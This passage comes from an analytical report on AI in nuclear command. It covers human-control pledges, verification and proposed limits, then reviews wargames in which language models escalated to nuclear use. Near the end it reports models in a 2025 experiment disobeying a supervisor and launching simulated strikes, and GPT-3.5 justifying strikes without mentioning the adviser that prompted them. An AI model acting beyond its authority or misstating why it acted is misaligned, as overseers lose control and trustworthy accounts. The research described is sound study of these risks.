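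Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. Ukrainian analysts learned about a Russian drone's targeting software by taking apart the wreckage. Nobody outside the government concerned can examine nuclear command software this way, so other countries have to rely on official statements and intelligence.

Governments accept human control more readily in nuclear command than for autonomous weapons. The Associated Press reported that talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with no firm commitment to limit them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* offers one explanation for the difference, arguing that Biden and Xi found it so easy to agree on human control because political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives. Jamming also gives armies a practical reason to let drones choose targets, whereas McGuire thought that fully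 autonomous nuclear delivery systems might offer only a marginal advantage.

The pledges were easy to make, so they are weak evidence of restraint, but they can still be useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin's 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, states that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting the launch decision to a computer. Lowther and McGiffin's system with an automatic mode is very close to such a proposal, and the pledges would make it harder for an American government to adopt it.

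AI Frontiers also expects that leaders won't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. This is less convincing, because in the invented false alarm the information the leader is judging has already passed through the software, so he never rejects his own judgement in favour of the computer's.

Autonomous weapons could also cause a nuclear crisis directly, which Ford considers the greater risk. An AI system that plans conventional strikes might target a command post to help win the battle. If the enemy also uses that post to control nuclear weapons, its leaders might think a nuclear attack was starting and fire before they lost the ability to do so. Lin gives a similar example of an AI system that is authorized to attack satellites and destroys some that support both conventional and nuclear forces. Promises about nuclear launch decisions do not cover either case.

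### Is a human in the loop enough?

The Arms Control Association considers human control of the launch decision necessary but insufficient. Kimball argued in July 2026 that human control could not prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause in nuclear command. He also pointed out that the major nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. In its August newsletter, the association called the principle "woefully insufficient".

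Lin agrees that the pledges do not go far enough, because they do not specify what the person in the loop should do. But he is more open to using AI and has less faith in international limits. Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. Lin thinks it could predict when missile parts will fail, so that crews can replace them in time. The US military continuously checks the conduct, health and finances of people with access to nuclear weapons, and AI could flag changes for a human reviewer. It could also help confirm the identity of someone entering a restricted site, for instance by the way they walk.

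He offers several conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use similar AI, so there is experience to draw on.
- People have time to review the output.
- People can compare the output with a known truth.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Independent safeguards can limit the harm if it fails.

Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. Warning assessment fails the first four, because a mistake could start a war, no civilian task is very similar, there are only a few minutes for review, and the truth may become known too late. Careful design could meet the last two. Lin sees some value in using AI to resolve conflicting signals faster, but by his own criteria this would be among the riskiest uses.

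Kimball and Lin differ more clearly on international agreements. Kimball wants nuclear powers to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control of nuclear use. Lin considers any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable. Satellite photographs can show missile silos and submarines under construction, but not what a computer is doing. Inspectors would have to read the code actually running on the computer, and a government could easily disguise that code's purpose.

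Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying limits on AI with verifying earlier arms control agreements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable physical signature, and methods for examining the inner workings of a model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

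The difficulty of verifying compliance is a strong argument against relying on a treaty to limit AI that could find an enemy's submarines, because a country that cheated might gain the ability to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. It is a weaker argument against a treaty that requires humans to make the launch decision, because a government that secretly automated its launches would gain little and would put itself at risk from its own false alarms. States can keep a rule without verification if breaking it mainly harms the state that breaks it. A country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would have more to gain from automation, but it would also have a reason to announce its system in order to deter an attack.

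### Proposed limits

Kimball proposes "firebreaks", technical barriers that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. In particular, AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that can launch missiles. This separation would prevent a faulty program from launching anything by itself, and it is easier to check than software, at least for a government's own auditors, who can trace cables. But it would not have helped in the invented false alarm, where people relayed the error from one system to the other.

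A stricter rule would keep AI out of warning assessment altogether. This would preserve an independent human judgement at the stage where officers have caught most of the known false alarms, but officers would lose a tool that might detect their mistakes. The boundary is also hard to define, because software already filters the sensor data before anyone assesses it.

A narrower rule would probably keep more of the benefits. AI could search for innocent explanations and ask officers to look again, but its output could not be used to raise confidence that an attack is real. Officers would also keep a direct view of the raw sensor data. A faulty program could still delay the response to a genuine attack, but if enough weapons would survive to retaliate, that is much less harmful than starting a war by mistake. People could also still be influenced informally by AI output they had seen on a screen.

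Kimball would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a conflict. Ford makes a reasonable case against a complete ban. He believes a president under attack would have to choose from a limited set of prepared options, with almost no time to ask for changes. Software might show how many civilians each option would kill and let the president remove targets. He expects this to be worse than several days of advice from many experts, but better than what a president would otherwise have in a few minutes. Governments could get much of this benefit by using AI to prepare more options in peacetime, when people have time to check them.

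Shanahan's main practical proposal is that national security leaders require anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to disclose it. Leaders should also know whether AI shaped the intelligence and recommendations they receive. Disclosure could prompt an adviser to ask for the original reports and to check whether two matching assessments came from the same program, though it would not show whether an assessment was right. Kimball also calls for regular reports by military officials and for independent audits. Hays recommends attacking the AI systems in exercises to find their weaknesses, and designing them so that commanders can understand why they produced a given assessment.

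More time to decide would help, whatever role AI plays. Hays argues that the United States should put resilience and backup systems ahead of speed. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and Lin notes that a country without vulnerable land-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning. Such measures are politically difficult, but other governments could verify some of them. Satellites can show whether missile silos are empty, but not what software a command post is running.

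## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A government can keep its promise of human control and still let software advise the people in charge. Since 2024, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play national leaders in invented crises to study what the models might recommend. In the best-known study, the models reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, though that result depends heavily on the rules of the game.

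### How the experiments work

A typical simulation has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a written briefing on the country it leads, its rival's forces and what is at stake.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses from a list of actions that runs from diplomacy to nuclear war.
3. A program, sometimes a second language model, works out the consequences.
4. The model reads what happened and chooses again, until one country wins or the turns run out.

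Researchers have to repeat each game because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In some experiments, the model makes a single decision instead of playing a full game. This makes it easy to collect thousands of answers, but researchers cannot see how two leaders react to each other.

### The first experiments, 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time play the leaders of all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns. They tested five models: GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each game began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but all five models escalated, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A Stanford HAI policy brief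 on the study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), called the escalation patterns difficult to predict. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared how 214 national-security experts and teams of players simulated by OpenAI's GPT models handled a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and where they differed, the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were also depended on whether they wrote a discussion among the players before naming the team's actions. Describing the players' backgrounds did not make the models imitate those players properly. The game offered no nuclear options, so it provides no human baseline for nuclear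 use.

### Payne's 21 games

Most of the headlines came from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. The study matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The two countries in the games loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a much larger army and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable.

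Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and announced what they intended to do. Each model then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the rival's choice, and the action could differ from its announcement. Each action had a number that was hidden from the models. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target as 450, a threat to destroy major cities as 850, and an all-out nuclear attack as 1,000.

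Although fighting wore down both sides' forces, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A large enough lead won the game.

Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | All-out attack (1,000) |
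|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 per cent of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and other coverage presented this as the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons. The true share may be lower, because the category includes every action numbered 450 or more, and a threat against cities is numbered 850 even if nobody has fired a weapon. The figure is also a share of games, not decisions, so one strike in a 40-turn game is enough to include that game.

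Axios also reported that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In Payne's data, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements. Opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time after actions at the tactical level or above.

Payne's rule for accidents also complicates the results. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. A forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only escalate a crisis, that they happened 46 times, and that each model's totals include them. Two of the three all-out attacks were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen something less severe, a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini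 chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports this clearly but also writes that GPT "proved willing" to go that far, which his own data contradict.

### Deadlines and stated reasons

In nine games, the only end condition given to the models was a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against the other models and reached the tactical level only once in six turns as leader. With one, it won six games out of eight and reached that level in all of them. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. In one of those defeats, it was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve.

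Payne concludes that a model which seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. The evidence supports this well, but it is less clear that the deadline caused the change in behavior, because the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In one, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another included a warning about the destruction of the regime and advice to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, which would require playing the same crisis with and without a deadline.

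The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about credibility, reputation and opportunities that would soon pass. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once it reached the middle of the escalation scale, its actions were more severe than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that an accident turned them into all-out war. Gemini threatened the enemy's cities and called its own unpredictability a tool, although the briefing had already described one of the leaders as unpredictable.

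Payne found that the models mostly treated nuclear use as a practical question rather than a moral one. None chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The simulation's rules partly explain this, because a leader who conceded while the rival pressed on would lose ground.

It is uncertain whether the models' written reasons explain their choices. Payne made the models write their assessments before choosing, so that the text could influence the decision. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

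### The model or the game?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes the closest thing to a failed replication. Language models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely. The countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only in a third version, which told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers suspect that the game's objectives cause escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in having no menu of actions, so they do not know which difference mattered.

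In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation. Language models learn from published texts, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express doubts in private. A model may therefore have read far more about escalating a crisis than about ending one.

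Two experiments from August 2026 help to weigh these explanations. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 questions, five times each. The escalation questions offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, and no score rewarded any of them. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent.

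Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a very different task. A country with nuclear weapons faced a rival that had none and could not retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent told each model that its leaders expected to win and that a launch would win the game immediately, but did not mention civilians. Each model made one decision, on the last turn.

GPT-5.2 took part in all these experiments except perhaps the border dispute, so its results can be compared.

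| Experiment | What the task rewarded | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Taking territory | Reached the tactical level 17% of the time |
| Payne, with a deadline | Holding more territory when time ran out | Reached the tactical level every time |
| Touchent | Winning at once, without retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers |

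The units differ because a game contains many decisions, but the contrast is still large and supports the view that objectives matter a great deal. The choice of model matters too. When Touchent's game was played in English and the nuclear-armed country was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All five answers to the same escalation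 question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so an official who asked once could easily get advice that the model would not give again.

### From the game to the command post

A model may behave differently when it treats a crisis as fiction. Touchent found that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Games could therefore make models look more aggressive than they would be in a crisis they treated as real. That aggression could still matter in practice, because military staff often work with exercises and hypothetical plans, and a model might answer their requests as it answers a game.

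There is also little human data to compare the models with. Payne's games had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about the models but very little about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear war.

No government is known to plan to let a language model decide on a launch, so a high launch rate in a game is not an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Scale AI, which built NDM Bench with the Washington think tank CSIS, states in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

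The results matter more for models that give advice, because armed forces already use similar models for analysis, and a recommendation can influence people even when they have good reason to doubt it. Tao tested this influence in *AI-nuclear integration* with a false warning much like Petrov's. The 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had under two minutes to decide whether to strike first. In the last crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but a supposed AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

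| Group | Launched a strike |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| Adviser that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| Adviser that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

Most participants were not experts, and no group received the same advice from a person, so they might have deferred to any adviser. The result still supports deliberately including machine errors in officers' training.

Tao also gave the task to two older models, ten times in each condition. Without the adviser, neither launched in the last crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-4 launched four times and GPT-3.5 nine times. In five of those nine cases, GPT-3.5 justified the strike without mentioning the adviser. Those omissions are a good reason not to rely on a model's explanation of its own advice, and the launches suggest that a second model may repeat the first one's error instead of catching it.

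A model that can act as well as advise might ignore its instructions. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Enhanced reasoning did not reduce the risk. This suggests that anyone who delegates a task to a model needs technical barriers it cannot cross, in addition to instructions that limit its authority. The experiment does not show how a model would behave in a real military system, or that no future model could be trusted to keep to its limits.

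### What a better test would need

None of Payne's scenarios requires a leader to judge whether a warning is true. In the first-strike scenario, each leader learns from the briefing that there is credible evidence of an attack being prepared. The 30 actions available to leaders also do not include asking for another sensor report, which is how American officers exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A test of judgement in a nuclear crisis should include warnings that may be false and the option to check them.

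Researchers could base scenarios on known false alarms: realistic test data on live screens, missile counts that change at random, five reported launches with no visual confirmation, or a single unannounced rocket. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have launched in September 1983. Researchers could test that claim, but they would have to disguise the case, because today's models were probably trained on accounts of Petrov and might recognise the right answer.

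Researchers would also need to include scenarios in which the attack is real, so that a model could not succeed by calling every warning false. They should report how often the model believes a false warning, how often it dismisses a real one, and whether its confidence falls when two reports turn out to come from the same faulty source.

Researchers should give human officers the same cases as the model, with the same information and time limit. Some officers should work alone, some with the model and some with a human adviser, because the model's effect on a person's decision matters more than what the model would do alone. To find out what causes escalation, researchers should change the deadline, the objective, the list of options and the language one at a time. Jensen and colleagues also recommend shuffling the order of the options and checking whether the list leaves out answers the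 model would otherwise give.

Such a test would need many more runs. Claude never chose all-out war in the 14 games it played as a leader, but a model that chose it one time in five would still have about a 4 per cent chance of never choosing it in 14 independent games.

The armed forces would also have to test the whole system they intend to use. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends trials in which testers introduce faults to see whether a fictional report that has lost its exercise label could reach people making real decisions. Any change to the model or its instructions would require new tests. The published crisis studies already lag behind the newest models, since none seems to include one released in the second half of 2026.
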